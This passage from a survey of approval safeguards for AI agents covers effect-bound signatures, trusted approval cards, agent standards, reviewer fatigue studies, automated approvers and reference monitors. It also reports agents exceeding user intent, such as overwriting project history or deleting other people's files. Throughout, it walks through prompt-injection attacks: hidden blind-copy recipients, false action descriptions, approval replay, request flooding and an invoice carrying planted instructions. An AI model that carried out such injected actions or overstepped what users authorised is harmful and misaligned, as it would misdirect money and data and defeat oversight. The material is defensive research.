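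For an agent that runs on a company's server and has only a few narrow tools, the user's own computer may already be outside Reach(*A*), so a confirmation dialog there can be independent without a phone. If the agent controls the user's phone, a laptop it can't access would be a better place to ask for confirmation.

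## Whether the approval names exactly the action that runs

A confirmation channel that the agent can't reach offers little protection if the user approves one action and the software carries out another. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and a hidden instruction gets the agent to blind-copy a stranger. The user might approve the email without knowing about the stranger because the approval screen doesn't show the blind copy, the approval covers any email the agent sends that day, or someone changes the recipients after the user approves.

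Kodathala and colleagues designed ASU, their system with a gateway and a passkey on the user's phone, to prevent all three. It ties each approval to one exact action, which is called effect binding. It also has a trusted display, where trusted software writes the approval screen from the action itself rather than from the agent's description. Kodathala and colleagues say that none of the ingredients is new, and they use ASU mainly as a reference design to measure what each one contributes.

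### From a tool call to a signature

The agent sends the gateway a tool call

*q* = (tool, args, ctx),

where "tool" is the tool's name, "args" are its arguments, and "ctx" is the context, such as whose authority the agent is using. The same call can often take several forms. For example, an email address may or may not contain capital letters. The gateway therefore converts the call to a standard form,

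Δ = Canon(*q*).

Δ lists the tool, the kind of effect (such as sending or paying), every argument with its type, all the action's targets and an expiry time. Each tool has a fixed list of permitted arguments, and the gateway refuses any call that contains others. The agent may explain what it is doing, but the explanation never becomes part of Δ.

The gateway then computes

*h* = H(JCS(Δ)).

JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, is a public standard for writing the same structured data as the same string of characters every time. H is SHA-256, a function that turns any string into a 256-bit number called a digest. If anything in the action changes, so does the digest, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different actions with the same digest. The digest *h* therefore works as a short fingerprint of the whole action.

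The passkey signs *h* as part of a slightly larger digest,

*c* = H(JCS({tag, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*})).

The tag is a fixed label for ASU approvals, *id* identifies this request, and *n* is a number the gateway has never used before. If the user also chooses to allow similar actions later, *g* is the digest of that permission; otherwise, *g* is empty.

The approval then works as follows:

1. The gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only *id*.
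2. It writes an approval card from Δ and displays it on the user's phone.
3. If the user agrees, the passkey signs *c* after a fingerprint or PIN check.
4. The gateway verifies the signature with the user's public key.
5. When the agent repeats its request with *id*, the gateway runs the stored Δ, once.

If the agent sends different arguments in the last step, their digest doesn't match *h* and nothing runs. Banks use dynamic linking to tie a code to a payment's amount and payee, and ASU extends this to every argument of any tool call. The gateway's work takes a few milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from the user reading and deciding.

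### The email with a hidden recipient

The signature covers the blind copy whether or not the user knows about it, so the display matters as much as the cryptography. Kodathala and colleagues prepared two versions of the approval request for the emailed report. The first shows only the agent's description, which gives the boss's address and the subject line but omits the blind copy. The second, ASU's card, lists both recipients in its heading, gives their number in a warning line, and shows the agent's description only in a box marked as untrusted.

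Fifteen language models acting as automated approvers received both versions, along with the user's original request. All 15 accepted the agent's description and refused the card. One model accepted the description because "The action matches the user's request exactly", but refused the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

A card written from the call can still mislead, because the agent chooses many of the values on it. ASU therefore makes invisible characters visible, separates names chosen by the agent from the gateway's labels, and puts every recipient in the heading. Two different actions must never produce the same card.

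### How much each part helps

No people took part in the experiments. Language models or simple programs acted as the approvers, so the results show what a display makes it possible to notice, but not how often people would notice it.

#### Attacks after approval

Four of the scripted attacks take place after the user has approved something. They swap the arguments, use an approval twice, stretch a permission for similar actions to a new recipient, or change which file a path leads to. The simulated approver read each request but missed some details, at rates the researchers had assumed. When an approval covered a whole run or session instead of one action, all four attacks succeeded every time. With the same approver, none succeeded against ASU, as expected, since an approval that fits only one action can't be used for another.

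#### False descriptions

Effect binding can't help if the user approves the wrong action. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 609 pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDojo. The simulated agent asked to carry out the injected action but described it as the one the user wanted. This time, the approver was a program that compared what it was shown with what the user's task required.

The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw only the agent's description, and 3% of the time with the trusted card. All of the successful attacks with the card used actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. Kodathala and colleagues call this approver better than any person, so 3% is a best case.

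Another approver program relied on the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. The card made no difference for this program, and the attack again succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the rate to 5%. An accurate display can therefore still fail if it includes the agent's own explanation.

Showing only part of the action can also let more attacks through. When the agent described its actions honestly, attacks got past the approver that sometimes missed details 6% of the time with the full card and 20% with a card that showed only the payee and amount. Those two details may be enough for a bank transfer, but they don't reveal an extra recipient or a changed message in an email.

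#### Permission for similar actions

ASU lets the user tick "allow similar" when approving a card. The resulting permission expires, has a limit on its use, and never extends to new recipients, accounts, files or web addresses. The option can still make a mistake more harmful. Against a simulated approver that accepted 30% of requests without reading them, an attack that relied on a stretched permission succeeded 30% of the time without "allow similar" and 70% of the time with it, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

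#### Language models as approvers

The 15 models came from nine companies and included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious. The models caught 30% of the attacks when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the trusted card. The highest rate with the description was 52%, by Gemini 4 Argon, and the lowest rate with the card was 90%.

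The models never refused a harmless request based on the description, but they refused 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals came from placeholder text that the researchers had used in many of the test's messages and files, such as a note that a report would go there. The card displayed this text and the description did not. It was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. A card in real use would show real text, but it would still give an approver more details to object to.

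The models caught none of the hidden extra recipients from the description, because it contained no sign of them. One attack had the same description as a harmless request, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof shows that no decision rule can separate two cases that look identical. The card works because it gives the approver evidence not written by the agent. The card was least effective when the false detail was visible but plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and the models caught 88% of those attacks.

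### What the formal proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, an automated proof tool, to check a mathematical model of ASU. In the model, the attacker chooses every tool call and explanation, and sees every signature and everything the gateway returns. The model allows unlimited sessions, so the proof covers more combinations of events than testing could.

The main result is that if Δ runs under a given approval, the user approved Δ for that approval beforehand. It depends on three assumptions:

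- The user decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the user can register the first passkey.
- The approval page shows the card that matches the data the phone signs.

The last assumption is necessary because a passkey doesn't display what it signs. An approval page could therefore show one action and get a signature for another. The agent can't do this in ASU, because the gateway supplies the page, but someone who took over the gateway could.

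When the researchers dropped any one of the assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first assumption, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting a payment of 500 to the attacker. The user approves, and the signature matches the larger payment. The signature proves which action the user's device approved, but not which action the user meant to approve. In a dispute, a bank or employer could wrongly treat it as proof of both.

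The proof that each approval runs at most once needs none of these assumptions. But the whole analysis covers a model of ASU, not its roughly 5,600 lines of code. It assumes that different actions produce different cards, which the researchers checked separately by testing the software. It also doesn't cover free text that a user lets the agent vary under an "allow similar" permission.

### Approvals in ten software kits

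Kodathala and colleagues audited ten kits for building agents and found weaker guarantees. Some kits offer more than one kind of approval step, and the researchers could measure effect binding in eight steps. Three passed. One resisted changes made through the kit's own functions but not changes to its stored data. In the other four, the arguments could change between the approval and the action.

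Five of the approval steps accepted a used approval again if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run. The researchers judged that none of the kits produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

These attacks usually need access to the functions that resume a paused run or to the run's saved data, and a hidden instruction alone doesn't provide that access. Developers can close several of the gaps by storing each approval with a one-time number and letting only a trusted service resume a run. The audit didn't cover finished proprietary products such as Claude Code and Codex.

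### What existing standards tie an approval to

Several agent standards include an approval step but define it very differently. Kodathala and colleagues ran attacks against three of the designs below. The attacks that worked against existing designs mostly changed what the approver saw, not what the signature or approval covered.

#### Agent payments

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Google's specification for purchases by agents, comes closest to the reference design. The shopping agent obtains a checkout signed by the merchant, then passes the details to a "trusted surface", which shows them to the user and obtains the user's signature. This surface must not use a language model in any of its processing.

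The user's signature produces two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each contains a digest of the merchant's signed checkout. The merchant compares this digest with the checkout it created, so a mandate for one purchase doesn't match another. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that can carry these mandates, requires the purchase mandate to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signature. According to its *AP2 Mandates*, UCP also uses JCS to put the data in standard form, as ASU does.

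AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, and the agent later signs the final checkout with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check that the purchase stays within the limits. The user has therefore approved a range of purchases rather than one exact action. If the user allows any pair of running shoes under €100, a hidden instruction could steer the agent to a bad shop without breaking the limits.

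#### Approval on a separate phone

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a general method for asking a user for approval on another device. A service asks a login provider to contact the user, who approves on a phone. The provider then issues a token, a digital pass that lets the service act or obtain data. The request can include a short message that appears on both devices, so the user can see that both belong to the same transaction. This message can be just a random code, so it need not describe the action.

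An extension called rich authorization requests adds a structured description of the action. The login company Auth0 uses both for agents. In Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization*, the phone might show a request to approve a payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp. The agent's server software sends these details. The display can be accurate if ordinary code copies them from the tool call, but if the model writes them, the user is again approving the agent's description.

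The details are optional, but Auth0's version requires a message of up to 64 characters, according to Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA*. Kodathala and colleagues point out that approval produces a token rather than the user's signature on the details. So whether the approval covers only one payment depends on what the token contains and whether the payment service checks it.

Two drafts from 2026, neither a finished standard, would make such approvals easier to verify later. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding cryptographic proof of the user's confirmation to the token. *EP Authorization Receipts* (IETF, 2026) describes a receipt format that would let an outside party check a person's approval of one exact action without relying on the agent's software.

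#### Questions from a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its elicitation feature lets a tool's server ask the user a question through the agent's software. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server writes the message and the user can accept, decline or cancel. The server must tie the request to the user and to the software that relays it, but the rules don't require it to tie the answer to a particular action.

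MCP's elicitation feature was designed to collect information, but for passwords and payment details, the server must instead send the user to a web page outside the agent's software. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page. A payment page could show an exact amount and payee for the user to approve, but under MCP, that is up to whoever runs the page.

#### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

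In April, Microsoft (2026) listed approval workflows among the features of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. In June, Kodathala and colleagues described a more exact design, which computes a digest of the whole action, accepts each approval only once and refuses the action if a check fails. It doesn't accept a language model's output where a person's approval is required.

They found it the strongest of the outside designs they tested, but unlike ASU, it doesn't require the approver's signature. It also leaves the approval card and the choice of device to the software that uses the toolkit. Developers could therefore show the approver a bad description of the action even when the approval is well bound to it.

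| Standard | What an approval covers | Where the displayed details come from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent payments, user present | One checkout and its payment | The mandate, shown by software without a language model |
| Agent payments, user away | Any purchase within signed limits | The limits, shown by the same kind of software |
| CIBA alone | A login or access request | The service that asks |
| CIBA with rich authorization requests | The listed details, if the receiving service enforces them | The agent's backend |
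| MCP elicitation | One answer to a server's question | The tool's server |
| Microsoft's design | One exact action, once | The software that uses the toolkit |

### When the action is a click

All of this assumes that the tool call specifies what will happen. An email call contains the recipients, but an agent that works through a screen may specify only where to click. In *HybridCUA* (2026), for instance, a left click is specified by a pair of pixel coordinates and an optional key to hold down.

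Suppose such an agent is about to click the button that sends €900 to a stranger. The gateway could put the click in standard form, compute its digest, show its exact coordinates on a trusted screen and obtain a valid signature. Even if every step worked, the user would not know they had approved a payment, because the screen would show only coordinates.

#### Naming the target

One remedy is to identify the object under the pointer. *Tactile* (2026) gives an agent a list of buttons, fields and other objects, with their text and the source of that information, so that the agent selects an object rather than a position on the screen. If this information is missing or unreliable, the agent can work from the image instead. The approach is mainly meant to make computer use easier to inspect, not to secure approvals.

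*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a check that runs after the agent proposes a click but before the click happens. Separate software classifies both the picture of the click target and the agent's stated reason, which takes about 14 milliseconds per click. The check could catch an agent that says it is closing a window but is about to press "Delete". But a picture of a button doesn't show what the button does, and whoever builds the page can give the button any label.

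#### Reading the form behind the button

On a web page, software can inspect the underlying action instead of relying on its label. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that reads the form the agent is about to submit, including the destination site and any recipient, amount or file. The browser shows these details on a card in its own interface, where the page can't change them. The card also shows whether the details came from the user's request or from the page. After the user approves, the browser checks the action again just before carrying it out, in case the page has changed.

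Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, including legitimate tasks, with a program standing in for the user. Depending on the language model, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card and never with it. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card in place. The card never wrongly blocked a legitimate task, so the remaining failures presumably had other causes, such as the models' mistakes.

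This is good evidence that an approval can name exactly what a click on a web form will do. It applies less well elsewhere because the browser depends on the page's underlying structure, and a desktop program seen only through screenshots may offer no such structure. Some web buttons also run a script instead of submitting a form, and the script may do something that the visible fields don't show. For payments and messages, it would often be simpler to give the agent a dedicated tool that states the recipient and content, and to block it from paying or sending messages by clicking.

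### When a command hides its effects

A terminal command contains more information than a click but can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, gives the example of an ordinary build command for a project that contains a malicious component. The command secretly reads the user's login key and changes a settings file. An approval prompt would show the exact command that runs, but neither of these effects.

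In 52 of the reports, filters examined the text of a command but not its effect on files. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user can approve the actual changes instead of predicting them from the command.

Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes remained on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and users had to step in less often. But holding back changes can't undo a sent email or a leaked secret, so YoloFS also asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

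### The same effect by another route

An agent may be able to do the same thing in several ways. For example, it could give someone access to a software project by clicking in a settings window, typing a command or calling the service directly. These methods may have different defaults, so an approval for one isn't necessarily safe to use for another.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes applying the same rules to an effect whichever route the agent takes, but limiting each approval to one route. If the agent switches from a settings window to a command, the approval becomes void and the system prepares the action again. The system also checks the current state just before acting, because a project's name may by then refer to a different project. An action counts as done only when the service that carried it out returns a matching receipt.

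Zhu and Wang's reference version covers 12 kinds of effect and 60 routes through five kinds of interface. In 168 tests of the final check before an action, every outcome matched the specification. But the guarantee covers only routes that the developers have listed, and Zhu and Wang don't claim that their method can find unlisted ones.

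## Whether the person approving notices a wrong action

Even with an independent channel and an accurate display, the user has to read each request and refuse the wrong ones. The third premise is that they do this every time. Agents' requests are mostly routine, and people who approve many tend to pay less attention to each, a problem called approval fatigue. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people catch a wrong request.

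### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the largest of these studies in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

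The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, which can review actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Fatigue can explain only part of this result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The later drop may also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

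In this test, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic was making the classifier its default when it published these figures, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could do them little harm, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, which an overcautious approver would block too. These are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to developers in general, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The main limitation for out-of-band verification is that the prompts appeared in the same window as the agent.

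Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most permission requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, and users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can read as a whole than with a single command.

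### Reviewing when wrong requests are common

People are better at noticing wrong requests when there are many of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

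Participants who had to approve every action accepted 40% of the seven wrong ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight routine actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven wrong ones. This group accepted 46% of the wrong actions, so having fewer requests did not make them noticeably more careful.

A third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then accepted 67% of the wrong requests they saw. Yan cannot explain why this group did worse, and assigned some of its members non-randomly.

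The actions in this study came from an overeager assistant, not an attacker, and participants may have welcomed some of them. In the group that approved everything, 88% accepted a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The group accepted the other actions 32% of the time.

#### What the approver needs to see

An approval request can name the exact action and still leave out why it is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the agent put the wrong data in the file at an earlier step.

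The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Wrong requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
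| The user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, wrong approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the final screen than with the log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

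The final screen's 24% is probably optimistic for everyday use, because these volunteers were there to review requests and half of the requests were wrong. A hidden instruction may produce one wrong request among hundreds, which is closer to Anthropic's test.

### Whether a separate device helps people notice

No published study appears to have tested whether people notice more wrong actions when they approve an agent's actions on a separate device. Kodathala and colleagues found that their trusted card helped language models catch wrong actions, but they leave the question about people to a future user study.

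Using a separate device for approval could make people more or less likely to notice a wrong action. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised agent, such as choosing a job candidate when a résumé contained hidden instructions. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the person's work and were easy to check, while some other warnings increased trust in the agent.

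A request on a phone interrupts the user and takes their attention away from the agent's explanation. But the screen is small, and the documents needed to check the request may be on the computer. The phone makes checking harder if the user has to go back to the agent's window to work out what a payment is for.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether an organisation's approvers actually check proposals. The organisation occasionally sends them a materially wrong proposal, and software stops it from taking effect whatever they answer. Such a test could also compare how often approvers notice the error on a phone and in a dialog on the computer.

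### Asking less often

Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both.

People tend to post about an agent when something has gone wrong, so the reports cannot show how often approval works. They do show that an approval step can be switched off, or tell the user too little, when the agent is about to take a wrong action.

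Zhong and colleagues conclude that users should make fewer, better-informed decisions. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were.

#### A worked example

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives five hundred, and argues that the first will read each request more carefully. Anthropic's rates make a rough comparison possible. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in one session, and a hidden instruction causes exactly one of them. The calculation assumes that:

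- the harmful action is equally likely to come at any point;
- the user catches 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that;
- these rates apply to the user's own work and depend only on the number of earlier requests.

A user who is asked about all 200 actions catches the harmful one with probability

(50 × 0.17 + 150 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.08, or 8%.

Another user is asked to approve only ten actions. All ten requests come early, so this user catches the harmful action 17% of the time if it is among them. If the software includes it with probability *s*, the overall chance of catching it is 0.17*s*. Asking less often is therefore better only if *s* is above about 47%. Even if the software always includes the harmful action, the user misses it 83% of the time.

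A clearer screen could make a larger difference. If the second user caught 76% of wrong requests, as in the best condition Hossain and colleagues tested, asking about ten actions would be better whenever *s* was above about 11%. But the 76% rate comes from people who saw many wrong requests, so the real threshold would probably be higher.

Kodathala and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulation where each approval request made the person more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when every action needed approval and 62% when none did. When only amounts and new payees needed approval, the rate was 31%, of which 25 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed it. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation does not show what number of requests is best.

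### Limits on repeated requests

An agent under an attacker's control can make another request after the user refuses one. Kodathala and colleagues call this flooding. In their simulation, when the number of requests was unlimited, flooding always succeeded against an approver who sometimes missed details.

ASU allows only one waiting request per session, merges identical requests, limits calls per minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. Even with these limits, flooding succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. A few requests are enough to produce rates like these. An approver who has an independent 20% chance of missing each wrong request will approve at least one of three with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

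The same researchers could measure flooding in seven of the ten software kits they audited, and none of the seven limited repeated requests within a run.

A stricter limit on the number of requests helps more. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated an attacker with full control of an agent whose actions only a human reviewer could stop. They assumed that the reviewer started with a 90% chance of catching a harmful request and became less reliable as requests accumulated. Once the agent reached a fixed number of requests in a task, the software automatically refused any more. The table shows how often the attacker achieved a severe action, such as changing a machine's settings, and how many tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

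| Requests allowed per task | Severe action under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 17% | 95.4% |

In another run with no limit on requests, a simulated reviewer who never became less reliable from fatigue still let a severe action through in 93% of tasks, because even a small chance of a mistake on each request adds up. A limit therefore protects an attentive person too. But with a limit of one request per task, the attacker still succeeded in about one task in six, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

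Both simulations depend on assumed error rates. If real users catch only 17% of dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's test, even a limit of one would let most of them through.

### Automated approvers

The other response is to let software make most of the decisions. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending this to most of its Claude apps. Enterprise customers initially had to turn it on themselves.

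Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files, without a check. A separate language model checks riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but, like the reviewing model in Google's browser agent, not the raw content that the agent reads. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for an action.

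This model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it has flagged. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the two steps together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method. If the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI released a similar feature for its Codex coding agent in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. OpenAI warns in *Auto-review* that the feature checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, can make mistakes when under attack, and is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

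#### How often they miss

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave auto mode's classifier more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then retested the classifier, partly on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

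Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% that got past the classifier is not an estimate for ordinary use. But at that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attacks would get past it is about 52%. The same classifier also protects many users, so an attacker who finds a request that it approves may be able to reuse that request against many of them.

An earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, but 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes did not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

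In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently found the same weakness on a larger scale. They gave three coding agents vague but harmless requests, such as deleting old experiment files, and the agents sometimes chose files or jobs that the user had no right to change. The researchers then measured how often each product's automated approver allowed these actions, and repeated the test with a sentence that stated the limits.

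| Product | Wrong actions recorded | Approved with the original request | Approved with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

In 132 of the 143 cases, the missing limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the approver had no way to know it. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. Stating the limits also made the approvers block fewer legitimate actions.

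These rates are far worse than auto mode's 11% miss rate for dangerous commands in the tester study. The tasks explain much of the difference. Wiping a disk is dangerous whoever asks for it, but deleting an experiment file is wrong only if the file belongs to somebody else.

### What to leave to a person

The user often has information that an automated approver lacks. Someone who asks an agent to delete old experiment files probably knows they meant only their own. If the approval screen names the owner of each file, the user has a reasonable chance of noticing a colleague's name. An automated approver can't recognise the mistake unless someone has told it that the request covers only the user's own files.

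People seem to contribute much less when they must check every command in a long coding session. The measured gap is so large that automated review is probably the better default, even after allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result. Anthropic's data from real use also support this conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes.

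An automated approver can handle routine actions while the user, given the relevant details, decides a few cases that depend on what they meant. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But none of the tests shows that either kind of approver is reliable enough to satisfy the third premise, which allows no mistakes.

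## Rules outside the model that decide which actions need a person

People can judge only the actions that reach them, so something has to select which actions to hold for approval. If the agent's own model does this, a hidden instruction may stop it from requesting approval, much as one image changed the OpenClaw agent's rules about when to ask. Ordinary software with fixed rules can make the selection more safely, because no wording on a page can change those rules.

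### Reference monitors and the integrity rule

A reference monitor is a check outside the model that every action must pass before it takes effect. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 US Air Force study that set three requirements: no action can bypass the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

For the monitor's rule, Narisetty and colleagues start from an integrity rule that K. J. Biba published in 1977. When an agent reads untrusted content, its trust level drops to that of the content, and at that level it may not authorise a high-stakes action. Only an endorsement from a trusted source lifts the restriction. An agent that has read a stranger's web page can therefore summarise the page but can't send money without that endorsement.

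Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, turned this into a calculation. Their system, FIDES, labels every piece of data T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Let ℓ₀ be the label of the decision to call a tool, and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ the labels of the call's arguments. FIDES allows a consequential call only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T,

where ⊔ combines labels and gives T only if all of them are T. The result depends on where the data came from and not on what it says, so a polite, plausible injection does no better than a crude one.

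Taken literally, the rule would stop an agent from doing much after it reads its first web page. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted data away from the main model where possible. The main model gets a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs information about the data, a separate model with no tools can read the data and return only a yes or no, so a hidden instruction has little chance of reaching the main model.

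Narisetty and colleagues call systems of this kind "out-of-band defenses" because the check happens outside the model's input. Despite the similar name, they are different from out-of-band verification, such as a clerk phoning a supplier, and either can be used without the other. For example, a monitor can refuse a payment without asking anybody.

#### Where the person comes in

A monitor can refuse any action that breaks its rules, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such systems often ask the user instead. Under the integrity rule, the user's approval counts as the endorsement from a trusted source. The monitor decides when to ask, and the user supplies the missing information about what they want.

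How much human approval helps depends on what triggers the request. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker with full control of the model, facing a strict monitor that allowed only actions the user's task called for. In 23% of attempts, the attacker still did something unauthorised, such as putting a false statement in a permitted report. Asking a person to approve the most dangerous actions made no difference, because the monitor had already blocked them. When the person also reviewed less dangerous actions after the agent had read untrusted content, the rate fell to 9%, but the number of requests rose from 0.31 to 0.57 per harmless task. These rates depend on assumptions about how often a reviewer makes mistakes, but the comparison suggests that a monitor should consider what the agent has read as well as how dangerous the action is.

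### One photographed invoice, two designs

Suppose a user photographs an invoice from Harlow Printing for €2,400 and asks an agent to pay it. Someone has replaced the account number with a criminal's and added an instruction, in small print, for any software reading the page to email the user's bank statements to an outside address.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tracks where each value came from. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe how it writes the whole plan before any model looks at outside content. With the invoice, it would work roughly as follows:

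1. A planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but not the photo. It writes a short program: read the amount and account number from the photo, then pay.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. For the reading step, it calls a separate model that has no tools.
3. The software labels both values as coming from the photo.
4. Before the payment, it checks these labels against the rules for the payment tool. If the rules require an account number from a trusted source, it holds the payment and asks the user.

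The small print can't trigger an email, because the program has no step that sends one. It may mislead the model that reads the photo, but that model can't act. The program does include a payment, however, and only the label stops it from going to the false account. Even then, the user may approve the payment unless they check the account number with Harlow Printing.

#### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and put a list of rules between it and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The invoice might go like this:

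1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. They allow the agent to read the photo and nothing else.
2. After the agent reads the photo, the language model proposes new rules, such as allowing a payment of €2,400 to the account on the invoice.
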